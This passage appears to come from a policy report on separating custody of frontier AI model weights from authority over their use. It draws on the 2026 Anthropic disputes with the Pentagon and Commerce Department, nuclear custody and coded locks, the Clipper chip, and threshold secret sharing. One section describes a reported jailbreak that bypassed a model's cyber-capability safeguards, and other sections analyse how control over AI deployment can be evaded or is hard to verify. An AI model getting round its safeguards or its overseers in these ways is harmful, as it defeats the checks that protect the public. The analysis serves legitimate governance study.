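The usage terms bound the Pentagon only as far as it chose to respect them, but they still had some force. The department spent months trying to remove two clauses, although, by Anthropic's account, it never said it planned to do what they prohibited. If it had thought it could easily breach the clauses in secret, it would have had little need to fight over them. An organization that has its own lawyers and outside contractors and answers to Congress has reasons to take a signed contract seriously, even when the other party cannot observe what it does, but those reasons would not stop a custodian that was willing to cheat.

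Anthropic's remaining leverage was that it could refuse to supply its next model. That threat is strong only if the customer has no other supplier, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. Whether or not he was right, a developer that is the only one insisting on a limit may lose the contract without preventing the use it objects to.

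The government was still interested in Anthropic's models after the designation. In April the company began offering Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

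### The order of June 12

In the second dispute, Anthropic had custody of the model weights. On June 12, it received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most powerful models. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers, including American ones, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

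Anthropic said only that it had to cut off everyone "to ensure compliance". A mass-market service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago. Checking the passports of the hundreds of millions of people with access to Fable 5 would have taken far longer than an evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider what controls they would need to determine users' nationality.

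The government's letter gave no specific reason. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on Mythos 5. The jailbreak reportedly threatened national security, and the White House worried that China could gain access. Amazon hosts Claude and in April owned at least a tenth of Anthropic, so the warning apparently came from one of Anthropic's partners.

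On those facts the government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If a model can help an attacker break into important systems, a hole in its safeguards is dangerous as soon as a hostile state learns of it. Publishing the details would spread the technique. A suspension can also end once the company fixes the problem, but nobody can undo an attack.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. It understood that the technique bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which work in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The US government, Britain's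 AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

More broadly, Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. It said no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find and to catch attackers through monitoring. Anthropic still supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

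Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government did not give the company a detailed reason that outsiders could test. Accounts differ over which model the jailbreak affected. Ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals makes some sense if the government feared Chinese access. It makes much less sense if the worry was that the safeguards had failed, because an American criminal could have exploited the flaw just as well, and the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

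The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

### A veto without custody

The Commerce Department stopped the deployment by sending Anthropic a letter. The department did not have a copy of the weights, a decryption key or a switch to turn the models off itself. Anthropic disagreed with the letter, but its staff turned the models off the day it arrived. Executive Order 14409, which included a voluntary testing scheme, had been issued ten days earlier.

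In both disputes, the party saying no had no technical control over the model. Anthropic could enforce its ban on the Pentagon only by suing or by withholding future models. The government had the advantage because it could back its order with criminal penalties under export control law, and Anthropic's offices, executives and much of its business are in the United States.

Visibility also mattered, because anyone can tell that a company has obeyed when a public service with hundreds of millions of users goes offline. Outsiders could not have checked as easily whether a model was still running on an internal research cluster, and the order did not prohibit that as long as the staff using the model were American. The June episode is therefore good evidence about public deployment but weak evidence about internal deployment.

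The government was gentler with OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so OpenAI began with a limited rollout. Approving users in advance is more precise than cutting off users by nationality, because it can let people who defend software use a model while withholding it from the public. It also gives officials influence over who gets the model first, which can matter commercially. But a request has less legal force than an order, and OpenAI's agreement doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused.

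### An order to deploy

Neither dispute tested whether the government can force Anthropic to supply its model. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms, but he never did, and no court ruled on whether the Act allows that. He came closest when he directed Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the phase-out, but the company didn't have to be forced because Amodei had already offered a smooth handover.

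An order to deploy would also have been harder to enforce than an order to stop. A few people can switch off a service quickly. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude Gov and needed no order to run them. It lacked a newer model or one trained differently, and producing either takes months of skilled work by people who might quit, work slowly or do the job badly. A government can punish a company for refusing, but it would struggle to prove that an engineer was not trying.

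No custodian openly defied a stop order either. Anthropic obeyed Commerce, and nobody accused the Pentagon of breaking the two bans while they were in force. The courts decided whether the government could punish Anthropic for insisting on its terms. They did not decide whether Anthropic could enforce those terms against a military already running the model. A public authorizer with its own legal powers might fare better against the Pentagon than a private supplier did, but none existed in 2026.

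## How have nuclear states split possession of weapons from the authority to use them?

From 1947 to 1951, the US armed forces had no complete atomic bombs in their custody except during short periods of training. Congress had given the bombs to a civilian agency, so officers had to get one from the agency before they could drop it. The agency kept some weapons until 1967, but by then the government was beginning to rely on coded locks.

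### Civilian custody

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians, developed, built and kept the bombs. The military had the aircraft and crews, and the president decided whether to use the weapons. This arrangement restrained the generals but not the president, who could order the AEC to hand over the bombs to the military at any time.

The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the two decades of argument that followed. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. Officers replied that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. General Kenneth Nichols warned in a 1948 draft memorandum that when two masters control one function, confusion rather than ill will may keep people from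 acting. That June the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany while the bombs stayed in the United States. Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for custody in July, and Truman refused.

Civilian custody added little delay at first, because the few hours a civilian might take to sign the bombs over were short compared with the time needed to assemble them. Wainstein reports in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* that Air Force planners in early 1948 could count on two assembly teams, each finishing about one bomb every 24 to 36 hours. At that rate, 50 bombs would have taken the two teams 25 to 38 days. The teams could not assemble the bombs far in advance, because an assembled bomb stayed ready for only a limited time.

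The separation was also weaker in practice than in law. By 1950, military technicians did most of the inspection and routine maintenance under AEC supervision. At one storage site, code-named Baker, 11 AEC employees worked with about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. The AEC's staff could not have stopped the armed forces from seizing the bombs, so civilian custody depended on officers obeying the law.

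### How the military gained custody

The nuclear core of an early bomb was a separate capsule that a crew inserted shortly before use, so the government could divide a single weapon between two custodians. When the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military store bombs without their cores overseas, while the Atomic Energy Commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out. According to the Department of Defense, the military gained custody of the rest over the next 17 years.

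| Year | What the military received | What the AEC kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without cores, in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers | All the cores |
| 1951 | A small number of cores, sent to Guam | Most of the cores |
| 1953 | Cores to match the bombs already on ships and at overseas bases where the US alone could decide | The remaining cores |
| 1955 | More weapons, up to 600 kilotons each | Larger weapons, even those at military bases |
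| 1959 | Every weapon at a military base or on a ship, whatever its size | A reserve in storage |
| 1967 | All finished weapons | Nothing |

The military argued for custody mainly on grounds of readiness. Once the Soviet Union had its own bombs and the means to deliver them, American commanders wanted weapons beside the aircraft that would carry them, at many bases, so that one attack could not destroy them all. The AEC could not easily keep a civilian at every base. In 1956 the defense secretary pointed out that the presence of a civilian custodian on a ship might also reveal to a spy what the ship was carrying.

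Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that in the late 1950s designers moved to warheads with the nuclear material permanently sealed inside. These were quicker to use, but they had no capsule for a separate custodian to keep, so the old division was no longer possible.

Custody by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already become a formality for some weapons. From 1956 the commanding officers of ships and bomber bases could act as the AEC's custodians, so the officer who might want to use a weapon was also responsible for withholding it.

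Custody could still matter, though. In February 1961 the AEC's acting chairman held up weapons transfers that President Eisenhower had ordered four days before leaving office, so that President Kennedy could review them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, protested. In May, Kennedy approved the transfers for American forces but not those for allied forces. The AEC had no authority to decide where the weapons should go, but its custody gave Kennedy time to change the policy. Officers inside the chain of command would probably have carried out the original order.

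By 1966 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned to keep only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6% of the stockpile. It stored them at military sites and spent $293,000 a year on 36 custodian posts. The military already held the rest of the stockpile, including the warheads on missiles, submarines and alert aircraft that had to be ready within minutes. The AEC itself proposed giving up its remaining weapons, and President Johnson agreed in February 1967.

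### Coded locks

The Department of Defense concluded that the Pentagon had won custody but "was soon to lose the war for control". The change began in Europe, where the United States supplied nuclear weapons for allied aircraft and missiles. American custodians were supposed to keep the weapons until the president released them. In January 1960, however, NATO's supreme commander put some allied aircraft on 15-minute alert with complete American bombs attached. Members of Congress toured the bases late that year, and at one German airfield the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

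Their committee doubted that this complied with the legal ban on foreign possession of American weapons, and it recommended a coded lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying the locks, both for weapons assigned to American forces and for those assigned to allies.

The lock, a permissive action link (PAL), is a switch that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Early electrical versions used four-digit codes. Later ones use six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. If, for example, a six-digit lock allowed ten tries, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

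A skilled thief would be more likely to try wiring around the switch. Designers therefore placed later PALs deep inside the weapon and made tampering ruin essential parts, so that only the factory could repair the weapon. A PAL does not stop a thief from carrying a weapon away or taking it apart for its plutonium.

Someone who has the code to a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, can withhold permission but cannot set off the weapon from a distance, because the crew still has to arm and deliver it. The code therefore gives its holder a veto that works even if the crew disobeys. The armed forces resisted PALs for years, then accepted them partly because they could safely send locked weapons to more places in a crisis.

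The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes to enable and launch Minuteman III missiles, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. These codes divide control between headquarters and crews, rather than between civilians and soldiers as the AEC had. They can stop a rogue crew but not a president who gives a reckless order or a headquarters that misuses the codes, and OpenAI's Control Room has the same limit.

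### The all-zero code

A lock gives little protection if the people it should restrain know the code. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, argues that Minuteman crews did know it until 1977. They supposedly had to set eight dials to the correct code before launch, but Blair says the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Pentagon told Congress nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

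Blair answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual says the dials would normally be at 00000000. The launch checklist told a crew member to turn the enabling switch but had no step for entering a code. A 1978 checklist added that step. The official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, says a 1977 modification program required removing the code from the launch control center.

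Together, the manual and the checklist make Blair's account more likely than the denial. The manual alone does not prove that crews would have launched with eight zeros, because a normal setting could be just a resting position. The exact digits matter less than where the code was kept. The official history acknowledges that it had been in the control center, so even eight random digits could not have stopped a crew that decided to launch.

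The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, which weakened another safeguard, the two-person rule.

### Two people and two keys

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to watch each other whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls. In a Minuteman control center, two officers had to turn keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. This is segregation of duties within one organization, and its usual weakness is that the two can collude or both grow careless. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty for years and their superiors had ignored it. The new unlock code gave better protection because it came with the launch order and did not depend on both officers staying awake.

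A dual-key arrangement divides control between governments. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could fire a nuclear-armed Thor alone.

Officials disagreed about who possessed a weapon that took two keys to launch. Senator Clinton Anderson, whose committee oversaw atomic energy, argued in 1960 that dual-key missiles were under joint control. The Department of Defense agreed that control of the missile was joint, but maintained that the United States had full possession of the warhead because the American custodian could block a launch. The United States did have that veto, but "full possession" was an overstatement because the warhead was already mounted on a missile that the British operated.

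NATO used a stronger method for weapons that did not have to be launched quickly. For short-range missiles such as Honest John, American custodians held back an essential part, such as the arming plug, until they received an authenticated order. This was practical because those units expected several hours' warning of an attack. Thor crews expected less warning, so inserting a missing part would have taken them too long.

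NATO nuclear sharing still uses a version of this split. The United States keeps custody of its bombs at allied bases in Europe, and allied pilots would fly some of them if the American president released them, so those missions need the consent of both governments. Russia claims a similar division in Belarus. Ukrainian Prism's *Putin and Lukashenko’s Nuclear Blackmail* notes that, according to both governments, Russia has stationed tactical nuclear weapons there since 2023, but operational control formally remains in Moscow.

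### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

Ukraine became a custodian without any such agreement when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. More than 4,500 nuclear weapons were on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), from a forum on the historian Mariana Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb*, discusses what Ukraine could have done with them.

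The smaller, tactical weapons left first. It is unclear whether all of them had PALs, and Sinovets thinks this uncertainty explains why Moscow was so anxious to get them back. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the transfers in February 1992, but he could not keep the weapons on Ukrainian soil without officers who would obey him. The Ukrainian defense ministry, then under heavy Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the civilian leadership's consent, and the last tactical weapons were gone by May.

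About 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles and 44 bombers remained in Ukraine after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ukrainian officials told Pifer, a former American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, that only Ukrainian personnel ran the warhead storage sites. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this. Budjeryn had written that Moscow kept the three central sites, but accepted the correction after reading a Ukrainian missile commander's account.

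Moscow controlled the launch of the missiles in Ukraine because only the Russian president had the briefcase and six-digit code that activated the central launch system. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the preplanned launch codes were in the missile army's own underground command centers. If so, some of the codes were already in Ukraine, and Moscow's control depended on the central system that authorized their use.

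Kravchuk wanted at least a veto, and asked Ukrainian specialists to develop a "blocking button" that could stop a launch order from Moscow. When this proved infeasible, he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not supposed to carry out a launch order without it. Budjeryn calls this veto, which was never tested in a crisis, procedural because it depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty.

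The time Ukraine would have needed to gain operational control is uncertain. According to Time, senior Russian officers estimated that Ukraine would take six months to a year to break the codes, and said it was trying as hard as it could. But Robin Möser, another contributor to the forum, writes that Ukraine never tried to gain operational control. The officers also had reason to make the danger sound imminent, because Russia wanted the warheads back.

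Still, the estimate isn't absurd, because Ukraine had custody of the warheads and its factories had built many of the missiles. A lock may only delay a custodian like that.

Budjeryn puts less weight on the codes than on the difficulty of maintaining the warheads and eventually replacing them. Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor reprocess plutonium. It had the expertise to build the plants but not the money, and it got no further than a feasibility study for uranium enrichment. NTI's *Risky Business* reports the same two obstacles, the lack of operational control and the lack of a nuclear fuel cycle. Even if Ukraine could have broken the codes within a year, it would have needed much longer to build an arsenal it could sustain.

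Custody did give Ukraine something to bargain with. In January 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American money to dismantle the missiles and bombers, and security assurances. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan also gave up its Soviet warheads, and it now stores low-enriched uranium that belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. The uranium is held in a reserve at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, which can store up to 90 tonnes and received its first delivery in 2019. The reserve exists so that a country whose fuel supply fails for political reasons does not need to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for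 bombs.

The plant stores and guards the uranium, but the IAEA's director general decides whether to release it, using criteria the agency's board set in advance. The buyer must have lost its supply, be unable to buy fuel on the market, and have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA. Publishing the criteria makes it harder for the host or a powerful member state to influence individual decisions. The US framework for testing frontier AI models lacks this protection because its thresholds are secret.

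No coded lock stops Kazakhstan from seizing the uranium, but the country has little reason to. It is the world's largest uranium producer, and nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further. Inspectors can also count and weigh the cylinders, so they would notice a theft. The arrangement is good evidence that a legal split can work where the host gains little from cheating and inspectors can detect it, but neither condition is likely to hold for a frontier model's weights.

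### Always and never

In the 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the problem behind all these arrangements "always/never". Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because every added safety device is another part that can fail and leave the weapon a dud. In the late 1950s, engineers wanted to fit missile warheads with sensors that would allow arming only under flight conditions. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

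Nobody can set a numerical limit on the chance that a general disobeys, as engineers can for accidents. Since 1968, the American standard has been that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

Feaver distinguishes two ways of managing the conflict. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, for example by withholding codes from crews or storing essential parts elsewhere, which favors "never". Under delegative control, military commanders have that ability and sometimes advance permission to use the weapons. This favors "always", because an enemy cannot prevent retaliation just by killing the president or cutting communications. Feaver expects leaders to delegate more when they trust their officers and fear a sudden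 attack.

The United States has varied in how strictly it separates possession of nuclear weapons from the authority to use them. In 1956, while the Atomic Energy Commission still kept the largest bombs, Eisenhower gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in defending American airspace. In 1961 Kennedy's advisers recommended that local commanders in Europe be required to get the president's authority before using nuclear weapons, even in self-defense. For decades the Navy's submarines had no permissive action links (coded locks on the weapons), partly because contact with a submerged boat is unreliable. A launch instead required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

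Model weights generally need assertive control. If an authorizer wrongly keeps a model offline for a day, its users lose a day's work, but a wrong release may be impossible to reverse. Cyber defense is the main exception, since a refusal during an attack could let the attacker win. An authorizer could approve narrow defensive uses in advance without giving the custodian general permission to deploy the model.

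### Where the comparison with weights fails

The nuclear precedents depend on the impossibility of copying a warhead. The American standard for custody in NATO was that getting a weapon without permission should take an act of force, but someone may be able to copy weights without any. A permissive action link (PAL) can also disable a weapon after wrong guesses at its code, whereas a thief with several copies of an encrypted file can ruin one and start again with another. A chip-based lock on weights would therefore have to protect the decryption key as well as the file.

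Ukraine could demand something in return for its warheads because Russia and the United States could not remove them without its cooperation. A cloud company that refused to return a model's weights would have much less leverage, because the developer would normally have another copy. But returning the weights doesn't prove that the company has kept no copy, whereas Ukraine no longer had a warhead once it was removed.

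Warheads need specialized maintenance and eventual replacement, which limited what Ukraine could do with the warheads it held. Model weights don't decay, so someone with a readable copy can keep running it on ordinary replacement hardware, though it will fall behind newer models. Anthropic's main leverage over the Pentagon was therefore its next model.

The United States has used nuclear weapons in war twice, both times in August 1945, so a president can reasonably expect to approve every use. A popular AI model may answer millions of requests a day, so its authorizer has to approve kinds of use in advance and trust someone else to apply the rules, which makes control partly delegative. Breaches are also harder to notice than a nuclear explosion, because a forbidden surveillance query may look much like a permitted intelligence query.

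Finally, a nuclear weapon has no everyday use, so an air base loses nothing by keeping its bombs locked. But a developer uses its best model to write code, do research and earn money, and even the staff of a multinational AI project would want to run theirs every day. The American military took twenty years to gain full custody of its nuclear weapons, even though it had no everyday use for them. A model's custodian would have commercial reasons to seek exceptions from the first day, and many requests would be reasonable.

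## What do key escrow and shared keys show about dividing a secret?

Anyone who learns a nuclear weapon's unlock code has the whole secret, but cryptographers can divide a secret among several people so that each person's part is useless alone. In 1993 the US government proposed dividing the keys to the nation's encrypted telephone calls this way, using a device called the Clipper chip.

### How the Clipper chip worked

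The US government wanted the public to have strong encryption while still letting police with a lawful wiretap read the messages. It chose key escrow, in which third parties hold a copy of a key and release it only on agreed conditions. Dorothy Denning, who had reviewed the system as an outside expert, and Miles Smid, who managed it, described it in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994).

Every chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit key, a string of 80 ones and zeros. The computer that generated this chip key also split it into two parts. One went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to a division of the Treasury Department. The split used XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ:

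key = part A XOR part B

Suppose the key is only four bits long, 1011. The computer picks part A at random, say 0110, and works out that part B must be 1101. Anyone with both parts can XOR them and get 1011 back. Someone with only part A cannot rule out any key, because each of the 16 possible values of part B would give a different key. Blaze, a cryptographer, wrote on a mailing list that one part contains no information by itself, provided the split is truly random.

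Cutting the key in half would have been much weaker than splitting it with XOR. A person with the first 40 bits of an 80-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities left to try, which a computer can search, while a person with one XOR part still has all 1.2 million billion billion.

An encrypted call and a wiretap on it worked as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on a new session key, which encrypted that call only.
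2. Each chip sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It contained the session key, encrypted under the chip key (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum for detecting tampering (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" common to all the chips.
3. Police who intercepted the call ran it through a special computer that had the family key. This opened the field and showed the serial number, but the session key was still encrypted.
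4. The police certified to both escrow agents that they had legal authority for the wiretap, and a government attorney confirmed it.
5. Officers from each agent brought their part of the chip key on a disk. The computer combined the parts, decrypted the session key and then decrypted the call.
6. When the authorization ran out, the police had to erase the chip key and send both agents confirmation.

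To guard against insiders, officers from both escrow agents had to be in the room while technicians programmed the chips, and if one officer stepped out, everyone had to leave. The officers could load their disks into the police computer but were not allowed to use it to decrypt calls.

These rules protected well against a dishonest employee but much less well against a dishonest government. Both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, the first agency due to use the system. The agents also had little discretion, because the rules required them to release their parts when they received a proper certification. They checked paperwork, so a convincing false certification would have deceived both at once.

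### The 16-bit checksum

The government also had to stop users from using the strong encryption while sending a useless LEAF. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested how well the system prevented this. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the National Security Agency, which had designed Clipper, gave him samples of a related card for encrypting email and agreed to let him publish his findings.

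The receiving card would not decrypt a message without a valid LEAF. But it did not have the sender's chip key or serial number, so it could test only the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random LEAF would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could feed random LEAFs into a card until one passed, then send that one with the message. The recipient's card would work normally, but police who opened the LEAF would find nonsense instead of the session key.

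Denning and Smid put the average search at about 42 minutes, at 26 tries a second. At that speed a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years, but the other contents of the LEAF left only 16 bits for it.

Officials replied that the flaw hardly mattered. Denning and Smid noted that the attack was impractical for live telephone calls, that AT&T's telephone device timed out if no valid field arrived quickly, and that production cards could lock after too many bad fields. NIST (1994) said the technology had met its basic design objective. They were right about telephone calls. An email sender could easily spend 42 minutes of computer time on the attack, though a lock on the card might have prevented it. Denning and Smid added that anyone trying to avoid the government could use other encryption anyway, at least with a willing partner. That makes the short checksum seem less serious, but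 it is a worse problem for Clipper as a whole, because criminals could use other encryption too.

Blaze doubts that his discovery caused the scheme to fail. AT&T was the only company that sold a full product based on it, and its telephone device cost more than $1,000 when software was starting to provide encryption almost for free. In a February 1994 Federal Register notice, the government said that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose new laws to limit encryption. The government's main leverage was export control, because manufacturers could sell escrowed products abroad more easily than other strong encryption. When it relaxed the export rules at the end of the decade, companies lost their main reason to accept escrow.

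### The argument over escrow

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption*, which Blaze and ten other specialists first published in 1997, sets out the general case against escrow. The second edition (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) argues that quick, secret access for police always creates a route to the data that would not otherwise exist. Insiders may abuse that route out of greed or ideology, or because they are being blackmailed. The store of keys also becomes worth attacking. Escrow rules out forward secrecy, the practice of destroying a call's key when the call ends so that nobody can decrypt a recording later.

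"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" acknowledges that splitting keys can reduce the risk, but calculates that it at least doubles the cost of the escrow agents. Police also still need the whole key, so the system that reassembles it becomes a new weak point.

Most of the group returned to the subject in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after the FBI's director, James Comey, and Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to encrypted messages. The paper repeated the objections about forward secrecy and concentrated targets, and warned that hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to build and test the access features. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, but police want the data too quickly for that. Other countries would demand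 the same access. The paper pointed out that Chinese agents had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets. This is good evidence that spies go after lawful-access systems, although the database held names rather than decryption keys.

Comey said he wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and that building access in from the start was safer than improvising it later. Cameron asked whether a country should allow a means of communication that the state cannot read even with a signed warrant. A British government spokesperson made a similar case in November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and the spokesperson said the online world is "no different". In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence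 agency, had argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew of an access scheme. The European Commission says that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), quoted that figure while criticizing the Commission's plans for decryption.

Neither side disputes that police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance, and the 2015 paper explicitly accepts it. They disagree about whether anyone can build that access without exposing everybody else. Comparing it to a house search is misleading, because police can search one house without collecting a copy of every citizen's front-door key. But the critics' reassurance that police can manage without escrow is dated. Blaze noted in 2011 that police had met encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps, and that it had never stopped them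 from getting the evidence. Phones and messaging services have since begun encrypting much more by default.

Governments still seek access to encrypted data. Britain served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep the ability to read the contents of iCloud accounts. Apple's Advanced Data Protection creates and stores the keys on users' devices, so Apple has the files but cannot read them. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, that Britain had narrowed its demand to users in the UK and that Apple was challenging it again. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), decided on November 19, confirmed for the first time that the notice existed. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful,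 and Martin reports that a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

Advanced Data Protection separates custody from control: Apple stores the files, but users hold the keys, so Apple could not comply with a lawful request for the contents. The British government responded by ordering Apple to undo the separation, and Apple withdrew the product in Britain instead. A government could give a custodian of model weights the same kind of order, so a separation that depends on one country's permission lasts only as long as that country's policy allows it.

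The European Commission (2025) promised a "technology roadmap" for 2026 that would look for ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data while safeguarding cybersecurity. The digital rights group EFF and more than 80 other signatories replied that no such method exists for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Much of the European dispute is now about scanning messages, including on the user's device before encryption, rather than escrow. By December 1, 2026, 594 scientists had signed an open letter against such scanning, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026).

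Several of these objections are much weaker for model weights. Clipper's successors would have had to protect hundreds of billions of session keys for people who never agreed to the escrow, and deliver any of them within hours without the owner noticing. A developer has a few copies of a model, would know about the arrangement, and could often wait a day for approval. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1998 that small systems for recovering keys are not difficult to build. Insiders could still abuse their access, however, and the escrow would still attract attackers and be vulnerable when the parts of the secret are reassembled.

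### Shamir's threshold scheme

Another drawback of Clipper's XOR split was that nobody could recover the key if either agent lost its part. Each agent therefore kept four copies of its disks at two sites, and each extra copy increased the risk of theft.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir had published a better method in his 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. His threshold scheme lets any *k* of *n* holders recover the secret, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. A 2-of-3 scheme can survive the loss of one share without any copies of the shares.

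The simplest version uses a straight line. Two points determine a line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. The secret is the height of the line where *x* is 0, and each holder gets one other point on the line.

Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer, the person who divides it, picks a slope at random, say 3, and does all the arithmetic modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13:

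y = 7 + 3x (mod 13)

- At x = 1, y = 10, so the first share is (1, 10).
- At x = 2, y = 13, which leaves remainder 0, so the second share is (2, 0).
- At x = 3, y = 16, which leaves remainder 3, so the third share is (3, 3).

The first and third holders can now recover the secret without the second. Between their points, x increases by 2 and y changes by 3 − 10 = −7, which is the same as 6 modulo 13, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

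From one share, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10, modulo 13. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 7, the slope would be 3, and if it were 12, the slope would be 11, because 23 leaves remainder 10. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than before, however fast the holder's computer is. In ordinary arithmetic, without the modulus, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could tell that the secret was below 10.

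Real systems use a huge prime number in place of 13. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Requiring more holders takes a curve of higher degree.

Splitting a secret protects it only while it is in pieces. The dealer who creates the shares knows the whole secret, and so does whoever runs the computer that later combines them. If that computer keeps a copy, the other holders can no longer veto later uses.

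Threshold cryptography can avoid the second problem. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature or decryption, and the holders combine these results without putting the key together. *SplitKey* (Laud, Pankova and colleagues, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in January, describes such methods for two parties. One party starts each operation, and the other tries to verify who is asking before it contributes. The design assumes that the first party protects its share poorly, as may happen on a phone. The paper cites large systems that already work this way. The method suits signatures better than files because every new signature needs the second party, whereas a decrypted file stays readable.

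### The signing ceremonies for the internet's root key

DNSSEC, an extension of the internet's naming system (DNS), adds digital signatures to DNS answers so that a computer can check whether an address is genuine. Those signatures form a chain that begins with a single root key. Someone able to misuse that key and interfere with network traffic could forge a convincing address for a bank or a government.

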